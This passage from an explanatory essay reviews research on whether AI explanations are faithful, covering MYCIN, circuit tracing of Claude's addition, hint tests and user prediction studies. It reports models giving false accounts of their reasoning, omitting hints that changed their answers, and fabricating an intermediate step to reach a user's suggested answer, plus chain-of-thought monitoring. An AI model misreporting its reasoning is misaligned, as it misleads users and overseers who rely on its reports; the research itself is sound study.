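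Adding the missing knowledge is hard because every step in a medical explanation can be broken into smaller ones, down to the chemistry, and the right place to stop depends on what the reader already knows. A false explanation could also teach something that a faithful display of the rule did not. Medical students used to learn that "bacteria eat glucose", which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis. Clancey still considered this explanation a useful memory aid, even though biologists had discredited it.

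Clancey also wrote a program that related 40 of MYCIN's meningitis rules to the stages of an infection. For the rule about alcoholism, it explained that alcoholics can inhale organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs and are more susceptible to infection. This teaches much better, but MYCIN hadn't used any of it to reach its conclusion. It was a justification added to a faithful explanation, and a doctor who trusted the advice more because of it would be relying on the medical argument rather than on anything MYCIN had worked out. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey called such accounts "post-hoc design rationales". They don't prove that a rule is correct, but they help people later understand why somebody wrote it, and improve it. For example, if new research showed that a form of tetracycline was harmless to teeth, an editor who knew the reason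 for the tetracycline rule would know to revise it.

### From written rules to learned models

Written rules work only where experts can put what they know into words. Davis thought his approach suited medical and financial advice but not the processing of raw signals in speech or image recognition. He also saw an advantage in programs that learned from examples, because they could discover things their authors didn't know. Some of those early programs produced general rules that a person could inspect, so a system could learn and still be readable.

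Today's language models store what they learn as billions of numbers, few of which mean anything to a doctor on their own. MYCIN's rules were both the instructions the computer followed and, in translation, the explanation the doctor read. A language model has no such shared text, so someone has to test whether its explanation is faithful. Its parameters also lack a record like the one TEIRESIAS kept for rules, which showed who had added a rule, when, for which patient and why. TEIRESIAS kept this record because experts had sometimes been astonished by old rules that seemed to make no sense.

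MYCIN never had the medical justification for its advice, so the change to language models did not take that away. A language model can easily produce the account of growing bones and discoloured teeth, but that account may have played no part in its advice. An expert who disagrees with the advice has no equivalent of Rule 184 to edit, and experiments are needed to find out whether the explanation helps people correct such a system at all.

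## A sum and a set of hinted questions: does the stated reasoning match the actual reasoning?

An explanation alone can't show whether it is faithful, so a test needs separate evidence of what produced the answer. Some researchers trace the computation inside a model and compare it with the model's own account. Others add a known influence to the question, such as a note suggesting an answer, and check whether the explanation mentions it. Tracing reveals more about a single answer, but adding hints works on thousands of questions without access to the model's internals.

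### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's lighter commercial models, for the sum of 36 and 59. It answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it said it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). Schools teach this method and it gives the right answer, but the researchers' trace of the computation looked quite different.

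Tracing is difficult because a single artificial neuron in a language model usually takes part in many unrelated tasks. The researchers therefore used a second network that imitates the model's neurons with 30 million units called *features*, of which only a few are active at once. A feature often responds to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or numbers ending in 9. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues call this second network a replacement model in *Circuit Tracing*. For a given question, software calculates how strongly each active feature affected later features and the answer, then removes the weak links to produce a diagram of the steps from question to answer.

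To find out what the features did when the model added numbers, the researchers recorded each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. One feature responded to sums in which one number ended in 6 and the other in 9.

The diagram for 36 + 59 had two parallel paths. On one, features for "something near 36" plus "something near 60" led to a feature for sums near 92. On the other, the feature for endings in 6 and 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together gave the answer. Claude's account was partly right, since the model used a memorised fact about 6 and 9. But the account left out the estimate and included a carrying step that isn't in the diagram.

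A diagram of an imitation network is only a hypothesis about the original, so the researchers also intervened in Claude itself. They found that the feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active when Claude completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of a volume is 1959 plus its number, so the correct year was 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, Claude predicted 1998 instead. This is the expected result if the feature supplies the last digit, because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

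Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to do them through many small adjustments that improved its predictions.

This was one sum on one model. The researchers say their tools gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. The study therefore shows that a model can answer correctly and still give a fluent but inaccurate explanation of how it got the answer. It doesn't show how often this happens.

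### People misreport their reasons too

People who add in their heads may also estimate first and then describe the method they learned at school. The best-known evidence that people misreport their reasons is in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977). In one of their experiments, 52 passers-by in a shop judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked directly whether it could have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it.

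Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe what caused their judgements and instead infer a cause from common beliefs about why people choose things. A shopper knows that people choose stockings for their quality, so she cites quality. Lindsey and colleagues think something similar happened with Claude, which had learned from its training text how people explain sums.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that demands for transparent AI often apply a double standard, since nobody asks a judge or a manager to explain what happened in their brain. On this view, Claude can acceptably answer with the schoolbook method because it gives a good reason to believe the sum is 95.

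They are right that an explanation doesn't need to describe neurons, but Claude's answer fails even by the ordinary standard for human reasons. "I carried the 1" is a simple claim about what happened, and the trace indicates that it was false. Shoppers who praised the quality of one pair of stockings were also wrong about their reasons, and a manufacturer would be unwise to redesign its stockings based on what they said. The experiment is a reason to be wary of both human and AI explanations, and people already take precautions against each other's. Courts require judges with a financial interest in a case to step aside, rather than just asking them whether the money affected their ruling. Treating AI systems equally would mean taking similar precautions with them.

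The two cases also differ. Someone who says they carried the 1 can normally do so on paper, and an experienced teacher can guess which sums children will get wrong. We need experiments to find out whether a model's explanations support similar predictions even when they are unfaithful. A model may also give the same false account to millions of people. But a model is easier to test than a person, because a human officer would soon notice if the same application kept coming back with a different postcode.

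### What a model can put into words

Most people can say which sport they are thinking of, even if they can't say why they preferred one pair of stockings. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found a similar division inside recent Claude models. They looked for patterns of internal activity that a model can readily express. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which small change in its activity would make that word more likely later in the text, averaged over a thousand texts. They named the set of these patterns the J-space, after the Jacobian, a table of how small changes in a system's inputs affect its outputs.

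In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it. The pattern for soccer was active just before it answered "Soccer". When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for rugby, it answered "Rugby". To check whether activity outside the J-space could have the same effect, they split the model's internal representation of each item into a J-space part, which accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of its variation, and a remainder. Swapping in another item's J-space part put that item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped in its remainder.

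Models also use information outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage with lines of a fixed width and had it continue the text. The model broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. When they asked the model how long a line was, numbers did appear, and it answered 46. Replacing the forties with sixties in the J-space changed this answer to 65. The same replacement did not change where the model broke its lines when continuing the text.

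Asking a model about its behaviour can therefore reveal accurate information that the behaviour depended on. But the question also changes the model's internal state, so a correct answer may describe information that became available only when somebody asked.

This may explain why Claude described the wrong method for 36 + 59. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 appeared in the J-space in order, then the answer, 49. A model could probably report such results accurately. But if the steps within a single addition run outside the J-space, as line-breaking does, the model would have had no estimate or last-digit rule to report for 36 + 59, and would have described the schoolbook method instead. This is a guess, since the two studies used different models and tracing tools.

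The finding is more encouraging about harder problems. Anthropic's research summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), reports that when researchers removed the most active J-space patterns, Claude still wrote fluently and picked facts out of passages about as well as before, but its multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. A model may therefore be able to report the steps of a deliberate argument. However, the tool used to find these patterns detects only concepts that match a single token, and many concepts take several. A model that can report an influence may also leave it out of its explanation.

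### The hint test

The hint test measures how often models' explanations leave out a known influence on their answers. Researchers give a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. Then they ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint is the likely cause, so the researchers check whether the explanation mentions the professor.

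Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) established this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the right answer was always option A, then asked a new question. Both models chose A more often and wrote step-by-step arguments for it even when it was wrong. Across 13 tasks, biases of this kind reduced accuracy by as much as 36 per cent. Of the 426 explanations they read that supported a biased answer, only one mentioned the bias.

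Those models are now very old, and developers have since trained models specifically to write long reasoning traces. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of these in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They measured how often the trace acknowledged the hint when the hint had changed the answer. This requires a correction for chance, because a model may give different answers to the same question even without a hint.

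Take 100 questions with four options each, and hints that always point to an option the model didn't choose the first time. With the hints, the model switches to the hinted option on 30 questions and to one of the other two options on 10. Those 10 switches can't be due to the hint, and they amount to about 5 for each unhinted option. About 5 of the 30 switches to the hinted option would therefore probably have happened anyway, which leaves 25 that the hint caused. If the traces acknowledge the hint in 6 cases, the score is 6 in 25, or 24 per cent, compared with 20 per cent before the correction. In general,

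score = acknowledged switches ÷ (switches to the hinted option − switches to other options ÷ (number of options − 2)).

The formula assumes that when the model switches answers by chance, it favours no particular option and never acknowledges the hint. A score based on few switches is also unreliable. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released a filtering method in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that makes tests of this general kind less sensitive to questions where random variation dominates.

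The model in this example mentions the hint in its trace about as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did so in 25 per cent of the cases where a hint changed its answer, averaged over six kinds of hint. DeepSeek R1 did so in 39 per cent. Someone who relied on the trace to tell whether a hint had changed the answer would therefore usually have missed it.

### Telling models to report hints

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested eleven models available in December 2025, several of which now have newer versions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Some hints looked like hidden data marking that answer as verified, and others attributed it to a user who is usually correct. With an ordinary instruction to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7 per cent of 1,908 trials. The rate was 2.0 per cent for GPT-5.2, 7.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4, 43.0 per cent for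 Gemini 3 Flash and 48.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Telling models that researchers were monitoring their reasoning made little difference (21.8 per cent). When models were told to look for hints and say whether they would follow them, the rate rose to 100 per cent.

The 20.7 per cent can't be compared directly with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 25 per cent, because Mehta counted every trial, including those in which the model ignored the hint. In one of these, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered that GDP stands for gross domestic product, although a tag marked another option as verified. It didn't mention the tag, so the trial counts as a failure to acknowledge the hint, even though the model's explanation may have been faithful.

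The main experiment also had no version of each question without a hint, so its results can't be used to separate answers that a hint changed from ordinary mistakes. Mehta singles out hints about the user's opinion as especially dangerous because, in a further experiment, models chose the hinted answer in 45.5 per cent of trials and mentioned the hint in only 43.6 per cent. Those percentages don't show whether models failed to mention the hint in the same trials in which they followed it.

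Mehta's other experiments, which used only some of the models, make it doubtful that models know what influences them and will report it if asked, even though the jump from 20.7 to 100 per cent might suggest this.

| Measure | Ordinary instruction | Told to look for hints and report them |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the hint (main experiment) | 20.7% | 100% |
| Mentioned the hint (smaller experiment) | 51.4% | 86.4% |
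| Answered correctly (smaller experiment) | 43.6% | 27.7% |
| Chose the hinted wrong answer (smaller experiment) | 29.5% | 53.2% |
| Reported a hint when the question had none | Not measured | 68.2% |

The last row comes from 220 trials in which the questions contained no hint. In 150 of these trials, models told to look for hints reported one anyway. Asked to name the largest mammal, Claude Opus 4 wrote that the question's wording and the presence of the blue whale among the options amounted to an implicit suggestion. A monitor that relied on such reports would flag most of the harmless questions.

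But the true rate of false reports may be lower. Mehta detected acknowledgements by searching for terms such as "hint", "tag" and "I notice", and didn't check the results by hand. A model that wrote "I see no hints here" would apparently have counted as reporting one. The 100 per cent figure has the same weakness, because an instruction to look for hints makes the word "hint" likely in any reply.

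Models told to report hints also mentioned many real ones that they didn't follow. Across all conditions in the main experiment, models mentioned a hint and chose the hinted answer in 899 trials. Even if all 899 were among the 1,969 trials with the instruction to report, models mentioned the hint and chose something else in at least 1,070. Such a report isn't false, because the instruction asked what the model observed. But it shows only that the text of the hint reached the explanation, which isn't enough to establish what decided the answer.

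The instruction may also have changed the models' decisions. In the smaller experiment, models that received it chose the hinted answer almost twice as often. Some of the difference could come from the questions, which Mehta didn't match between conditions. But if the instruction did make hints more influential, the explanations describe a process that the instruction helped create, and they reveal little about how the models would have answered without it.

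Mehta gives another reason for thinking that models withhold what they know. After the ordinary trials, the model was asked whether it had noticed any hints and whether they had influenced it. In 99.4 per cent of trials it said it had noticed, and Mehta concludes that it had deliberately left the hint out of its explanation. This conclusion relies on the same kind of after-the-fact explanation that was wrong about 36 + 59. The hint was still in the conversation, so a model could find it by rereading the question, whether or not it had affected the answer. Mehta acknowledges that the question may have prompted the confirmations.

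### When an unmentioned hint works through the trace

Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test exaggerates unfaithfulness, because a trace can leave out the hint and still contain steps that led to the answer. They first reproduced the usual result on three small open models. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its trace failed to mention the hint at least 80 per cent of the time. They then tested whether those traces had contributed to the answers.

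One test replaced the whole trace with three dots. If the answer changed, the trace had affected it. In many combinations of model, hint and question set, the answer changed for more than 20 per cent of the supposedly unfaithful traces, and in one it changed for up to 60 per cent. Another test trained a model to unlearn a single step of its reasoning and checked whether its answer changed. For one model, at least half of the traces that the researchers could test this way contained a step that affected the answer.

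Their most informative experiment separated the hint's direct effect from its effect through the trace. Suppose a model gives option C a probability of 10 per cent without a hint. The researchers add the hint but keep the trace the model wrote before seeing it, and the probability rises to 30 per cent, so the direct effect is 20 percentage points. They then remove the hint and insert the trace the model wrote when the hint was present. If the probability of C is now 35 per cent, the trace alone has an effect of 25 points, although neither the question nor the trace mentions the hint.

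With hints from a Stanford professor, the effect through the trace was positive for all three models on all three sets of questions. It was larger than the direct effect in some cases and smaller in others. Results for two larger models were more mixed. With hints given as hidden data, Qwen-3-32B's traces made the hinted answer less likely.

This is good evidence that traces aren't just decoration added to a finished answer. But if the professor's opinion led the model to write an argument for C, and that argument led it to answer C, every written step may have affected the answer, and the reader still doesn't know why the model argued for C. Lindsey and colleagues traced a case like this. A user gave Claude a calculation that it couldn't do in its head and suggested an answer. Claude worked backwards from the suggestion to an intermediate figure that would produce it, then presented that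 figure as a step in the calculation.

In the loan example, the applicant's postcode could lead a model to focus on her debts in its trace, and that passage could then lead it to refuse the loan. The trace would be a real cause of the refusal. But if an officer corrected her debt figures, the model might write a new argument against her, because the postcode would still be in the application.

Zaman and Srivastava tested whether traces leave out the hint only because they are too short to include everything. They had the models write 128 traces for each question and calculated the chance that at least one in a given number would mention the hint. With the professor's hint, the chance was close to 90 per cent for sixteen traces from Gemma 3, Google's small open model, while for the other two models it stayed below 50 per cent. For hints in hidden data or visual marks, extra traces hardly raised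 the chance for any of the small models.

They take this as evidence that the missing mentions are mostly due to incompleteness. But if a single trace has any chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention rises with the number of traces. If each trace had a 13 per cent chance, sixteen independent traces would include at least one mention 89 per cent of the time, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89. Zaman and Srivastava reply that the differences between kinds of hint suggest something more systematic than luck, but the result for hidden data would also be flat if each trace had a near-zero chance of mentioning it. Chen and colleagues' findings also fit poorly with the idea that traces are too short to include the hint, because the traces that omitted it were longer on average than those that acknowledged it.

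Generating several traces could still be a useful check. A bank could request sixteen traces for the same application and look for influences that appear in only a few, though this would miss any influence that never appears. An ordinary user normally gets only one answer, and how readers respond to even one trace is a question for separate experiments.

The counts are another weak point. Zaman and Srivastava used a language model to decide whether each trace acknowledged the hint. Only 36 per cent of the acknowledgements it reported were real, and it found only 31 per cent of the real ones. They repeated their main checks on traces that contained none of the words in the hint and reached the same conclusions. But errors of this size could change a test's main result considerably, so small differences between models in automated hint tests don't mean much.

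Zaman and Srivastava propose treating the hint test as a measure of whether a model reports a known influence, separate from whether its written steps affect the answer. This seems right, and it leaves the test with a clear use. An applicant who suspects that her postcode counted against her needs to know whether the model would have disclosed it, and a low score on the hint test is a reason to doubt that it would. A developer who wants to know whether the reasoning helps a model solve problems can instead alter the written steps and see whether the answer changes.

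Traces may also become more or less informative as models change. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading traces can detect misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only a model's actions and answers. But in the same year, Korbak and colleagues called this a "fragile" opportunity that later training methods could weaken.

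## Can people predict and correct a system after reading its explanations?

Ordinary users can test an explanation by using it to predict what the system will do next or to correct the system when it is wrong. These two tests are simpler than tracing a computation or planting a hint, which are jobs for researchers.

### Predicting the answer to an altered question

*Counterfactual simulatability* is how well a reader can use a model's explanation to predict its answers to altered questions. Suppose someone asks a language model whether the newsreaders on Rede Globo speak Chinese. The model answers no, and explains that Rede Globo is a Brazilian television network and that Chinese is not commonly spoken in Brazil. The altered question is whether the newsreaders speak Portuguese. The reader will probably guess that the model would say yes, and a researcher can check by asking the model. The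 reader has to predict the model's answer even when it is wrong. If the model had wrongly learned that Brazilians speak Spanish instead of Portuguese, the correct guess would be no.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposed scoring explanations on precision and generality. An explanation is precise if readers' predictions match what the model does, and general if it lets them predict answers to other questions at all. If the model had explained only that the newsreaders don't speak Chinese, it would have misled nobody, but readers would have had no basis for predicting its answer about Portuguese.

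Many readers would guess the Portuguese answer without any explanation, so a fair test compares guesses made with and without one. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a version in which the predictor first sees the original question, the model's answer and the altered question, and guesses how the model will answer the altered question. The predictor then guesses again after seeing the explanation, and only the improvement over the first guess counts in the explanation's favour.

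### Twenty-eight people guess GPT-4's answers

Hong and Roth (2026) ran this comparison with people in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They collected GPT-4's answers and explanations for yes/no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The explanations were either reasoning traces or justifications that followed the answer. Twenty-eight student volunteers, most of them frequent users of language models, guessed GPT-4's answers to altered versions of 50 questions and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

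The volunteers' accuracy at predicting GPT-4 rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent when they saw explanations, or about 14 more correct guesses in 700. Random guessing would have scored 50 per cent. If the guesses were independent, the standard error of this difference would be about 2.6 percentage points, so the gain could easily be due to chance. Yet the volunteers' average confidence in their guesses rose from 3.21 to 4.38.

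The gain also depended on how the researchers altered the questions.

| Alteration | Example | Correct guesses without explanation | Correct guesses with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context added | "Is this animal a good pet?" becomes a question about a large wild tiger | 76% | 82% |
| Key term replaced | A cheetah has to outrun a sports car instead of a car | 76% | 80% |
| Assumption reversed | France has a president instead of a king | 36% | 40% |
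| Quantity changed | "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?" | 82% | 84% |
| New question by GPT-4 | | 46% | 47% |
| New question by Llama 3.3 | | 58% | 58% |
| New question by GPT-3.5 | | 56% | 54% |

Average accuracy on the four controlled alterations at the top rose from 67.5 to 71.5 per cent, but accuracy on the questions that language models wrote freely stayed at about 53 per cent. A researcher who had used only the freely written questions would have concluded that explanations don't help people predict GPT-4.

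The volunteers' notes suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also settled the altered question. For example, one explanation said that American schools give free or cheaper lunches to eligible pupils, so a volunteer could infer that GPT-4 would not think lunch was guaranteed. Explanations were less useful when the altered question changed a condition they hadn't discussed. GPT-4 wrote the questions with reversed assumptions to flip the correct answer, for example by asking whether Mount Fuji would stick out of the Sea of Japan if the sea were 4,000 metres higher. On these questions, the volunteers did worse than chance even after reading the explanation.

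Some explanations led readers away from a correct guess about what GPT-4 would say. After reading one that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, a volunteer wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth call such explanations persuasive but not diagnostic.

Hong and Roth also had language models do the guessing, and the gains were much larger. Explanations improved GPT-3.5's accuracy by about 30 points and GPT-4.1's by about 15. But the models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, and GPT-3.5 declined far less often when it had an explanation. In one typical comparison, it guessed on 57 per cent of questions without explanations and 91 per cent with them, while its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 84 to 88 per cent. Most of its apparent gain came from guessing more often. The volunteers had to guess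 every time, so their results don't have this problem.

### A reply to the charge that explanations are for show

Sarkar and other sceptics argue that a model's explanation has no real connection to whatever produced its answer. The prediction test is the strongest kind of reply, because it doesn't depend on whether readers like the explanation. An explanation written only for show could convince every reader without helping them predict an answer they hadn't seen. Hong and Roth's result with people is too small to support this argument alone, but a larger experiment with AI readers also supports it.

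*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested the explanations of 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases. In one task, a model read a patient's record and judged whether the patient had heart disease. Five other models then predicted its judgement of a similar patient, with and without seeing its explanation of the first judgement. Most of the second cases were real records that differed from the first in one or two details, which avoids medically impossible patients.

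They measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If predictors are right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 79 per cent with them, the explanations have removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, which counts as a gain of 30 per cent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 per cent on this measure.

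An explanation could help in this way without being faithful. For example, a model that calls a patient healthy and mentions his normal cholesterol reminds the predictor that cholesterol matters in heart disease, whether or not the model used that fact. Mayne and colleagues therefore compared each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. If general medical knowledge were enough, the other model's explanation should have helped as much. The model's own explanations were consistently more useful, even when the other model was stronger. Contrary to the sceptics' view, they therefore seem to contain some information about the particular model that produced them.

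In 5 to 15 per cent of cases in the same experiment, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue, and its explanation gave a principle of not taking active measures as the reason. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the four men. Both choices spared the women, but the stated principle would have led a reader to expect GPT-5.2 to let the car continue again.

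Explanations that help people predict a model's answers well on average can still mislead a loan applicant. Suppose a bank's model refuses people for their debts and also for having one particular postcode, but its explanations mention only debt. If 95 of 100 altered applications leave the postcode unchanged, a reader who believes the explanations could predict nearly all of those 95 answers and never suspect the omission. The test can reveal a hidden influence only if someone thinks to alter it. However, when Mayne and colleagues asked models to predict people's incomes, changes in education and occupation were more likely to produce misleading explanations than changes in race or sex. They did not find that models generally hid their use of sensitive characteristics.

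Deciding what to alter is harder in everyday use, where almost any detail could matter. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, searched for the causes of odd behaviour in models' replies to ordinary prompts. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 gave the output range of a short piece of code as 2 to 9, when it was 2 to 11. The code had two parameters named "max" and "min". When the researchers' software renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 runs, compared with 26 of 30 under the original names. Gemma had apparently relied on what the names suggested instead of following the arithmetic.

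Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI predictor three tools that describe a model's internal activity and asked it to judge whether editing a detail in the prompt would change the model's behaviour. None of the tools made the predictor more accurate than it was when it read only the conversation. The tools' descriptions usually included both the detail and the behaviour but hardly ever identified one as the cause of the other. Anyone who can rerun the model can edit the prompt and observe the result instead of predicting it.

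### Knowing where a translation goes wrong

Users often need to know when a system will fail, which is a different skill from predicting what it will say. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this skill with 45 people using a system that translates spoken French into written English. Participants could hear each French sentence and read its translation, and decided which sentences to send to a professional translator. A separate program then used the resulting text to answer a question about the passage. Participants earned up to 12 points for a right answer, with a deduction for each sentence they had sent to the translator, and lost 6 points if they missed an error that led to a wrong answer.

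Participants got better with practice, except those with little French. One group also saw a transcript of the French that the system had heard, and another saw likely errors highlighted in the translation. The group with highlights got the most answers right, 70.0 per cent compared with 64.6 per cent for people with no help. But it also had the lowest average score, 38.5 points compared with 46.9, because people tended to send away whatever was highlighted. They followed the highlights and learned little about the system. The highlights were also better than a real user could expect, because the software that made them had access to a correct text.

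The transcripts raised the average score slightly, to 49.8, but their effect depended on how well the reader knew French. People with intermediate French scored 56.7 with a transcript and 30.0 without. A transcript could show them that the system had misheard a word, a cause of error they could then look for again. Fluent speakers scored 54.2 with a transcript and 71.0 without, and Han and colleagues suspect that they read the transcript instead of listening carefully. These groups had only four to seven members, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the pattern fits Sun's view in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) that no single form of explanation or way of measuring it suits every task.

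### Editing the words behind a prediction

People with no training in machine learning have corrected a system through its explanations. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) built EluciDebug, a program that sorted messages into two folders, hockey and baseball. It showed the words behind each prediction, with more influential words in larger type, and a bar chart of all the words it used. Users could add or remove words, or drag a word's bar to change its importance. The researchers called this approach *explanatory debugging* because the system explains its prediction and the user explains the correction back.

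The edits changed the classifier's own arithmetic. EluciDebug estimated how typical a word was of a topic by counting, and added a few imaginary occurrences to the real ones:

probability of a word in a topic = (imaginary + real occurrences of the word) ÷ (imaginary + real occurrences of all the words).

Suppose the program uses ten words, which occur 30 times in total in the hockey messages and 30 times in total in the baseball messages. "Stanley", as in ice hockey's Stanley Cup, occurs 4 times in the hockey messages and never in the baseball ones. The program adds one imaginary occurrence of each word to each sport's count, so the probability of "Stanley" is 5 in 40 for hockey and 1 in 40 for baseball, and the word favours hockey by 5 to 1. If a user drags the word's hockey bar up far enough to add ten more imaginary occurrences, the hockey probability becomes 15 in 50, and the word favours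 hockey by 12 to 1. The program will apply the new probability to every later message that contains the word.

The experiment had 77 participants with little or no programming experience. Each had 30 minutes to improve a classifier that had learned from ten messages, with 1,185 more available. Forty used the full program. The other 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only put messages in the right folder for the classifier to learn from.

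| Result | With explanations and word editing | Sorting messages only |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the classifier, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |
| Messages sorted by hand | 47 | 182 |
| Accuracy gained per action | 0.34% | 0.16% |
| Final accuracy, using a limited set of words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Final accuracy, using every word in the sorted messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |

(Accuracy here is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed messages and wrongly included ones.)

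People who could see and edit the words understood the classifier 52 per cent better and got about twice as much improvement from each action. But when Kulesza and colleagues recalculated the results with a classifier that used every word (last row), the people who had only sorted messages did better, because they had supplied almost four times as many examples. When examples are plentiful and quick to label, a person can improve a system more by labelling them than by understanding the system.

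The 52 per cent may also overstate how much the explanations helped. The test of understanding used a new set of messages, and only participants who had used the full program received a chart of the important words to go with it, so some of their advantage came from being able to read the chart. The chart didn't show that the classifier was more likely to choose the folder with more messages, and these participants averaged only 1.8 points out of 8 on that part, although the program had explained it for every prediction. The same group had both the explanations and the ability to edit, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

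Even so, the result is better evidence than the TEIRESIAS demonstration, in which the program's author repaired an error he had planted. EluciDebug worked because its explanations showed the actual words the classifier used in its calculation. Users didn't need to wonder whether an explanation was faithful, and they could change the system by changing the explanation. Kulesza and colleagues chose a simple classifier partly for this reason and left open whether other kinds of model would be suitable.

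### A model that names its own bias

When a user criticises a language model's answer, the model can give a thoughtful explanation of what went wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) gives a reason not to take such an explanation as a sign of good judgement. Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, handwrote answers to a question about happiness. The 17-year-old wrote formally and cautiously, while the 45-year-old joked about hockey tickets. Lee asked six language models to match the answers to the writers' ages and sexes. In 603 sessions, she then told the model the correct matches and asked it to explain its choices.

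DeepSeek V4 was the most willing to criticise itself. It used a word such as "stereotype" or "stereotyping" in 68 of its 114 explanations, and in the passages Lee read, it applied the word to its own reasoning. Yet when the models saw the three texts without background, DeepSeek V4 had the lowest accuracy of the six (23 per cent, where random matching would score 33) and the highest average confidence (88 per cent). It attributed the teenager's answer to an adult 90 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 was right 94 per cent of the time and used such words in 18 of 96 explanations.

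A model that makes more mistakes has more to apologise for, which could explain part of this contrast. But GPT-4o and Grok 4.5 also did no better than chance, and GPT-4o mentioned stereotypes in only 2 of 114 explanations and Grok 4.5 in only 5 of 113. How often a model mentions its bias seems to have little to do with how biased its answers are. Lee's evidence for this is narrow. She used three texts on one topic, all chosen because they defy the stereotype, and she counted words without having several people judge what they meant. She also had no human guesses for comparison.

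The experiment didn't test whether DeepSeek V4 could learn from its own diagnosis, because each session started with no memory of the others. Lee acknowledges this and suggests a follow-up in which the model would try again after being told the truth in the same conversation, with the texts in a new order.

Another of her results comes close to this. She added a sentence to the request, asking the model to consider that writers may adapt their style to their audience, as a student does when writing for a teacher. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 63 to 84 per cent. DeepSeek V4's accuracy did not improve, even though the added sentence addressed the same mistake that the model readily described afterwards. It went from 23 to 18 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

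### Correcting a conversation and correcting a model

A user's correction can help within one conversation, but it doesn't carry over to the next, because a language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. The correction only becomes part of the text the model reads in that conversation. Some products save notes about a user and add them to later conversations, but these notes are also only text for the model to read. To change how the model responds to all users, a developer has to train it further or alter the instructions that accompany every request.

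A programmer who learns that the names "max" and "min" lead Gemma to misread a piece of code can rename them and get a correct description. But renaming them doesn't change Gemma, so the next programmer who uses those names will probably get the same wrong answer.

Several research teams have made it easier to correct a model during a conversation by letting users edit its reasoning steps. In *Co-CoT* (2025), the model lists numbered steps and asks whether the user wants to change any before it answers. If the user asks it to reconsider the second step under a different assumption, for example, it rewrites the affected steps. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) presents the steps separately and links those that depend on each other. When a user comments on a faulty step, the model keeps the correct steps before that one and produces a new answer.

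*Interactive Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar program, Hippo, which arranges the steps as a branching diagram that users can edit. In a study of 16 people, participants reported feeling significantly more control with Hippo than with a simpler editable display, and said they could make better sense of the reasoning and its assumptions. A stricter test than these self-reports would plant an error in the reasoning and count how often users found it and how often the answer was right after their edits.

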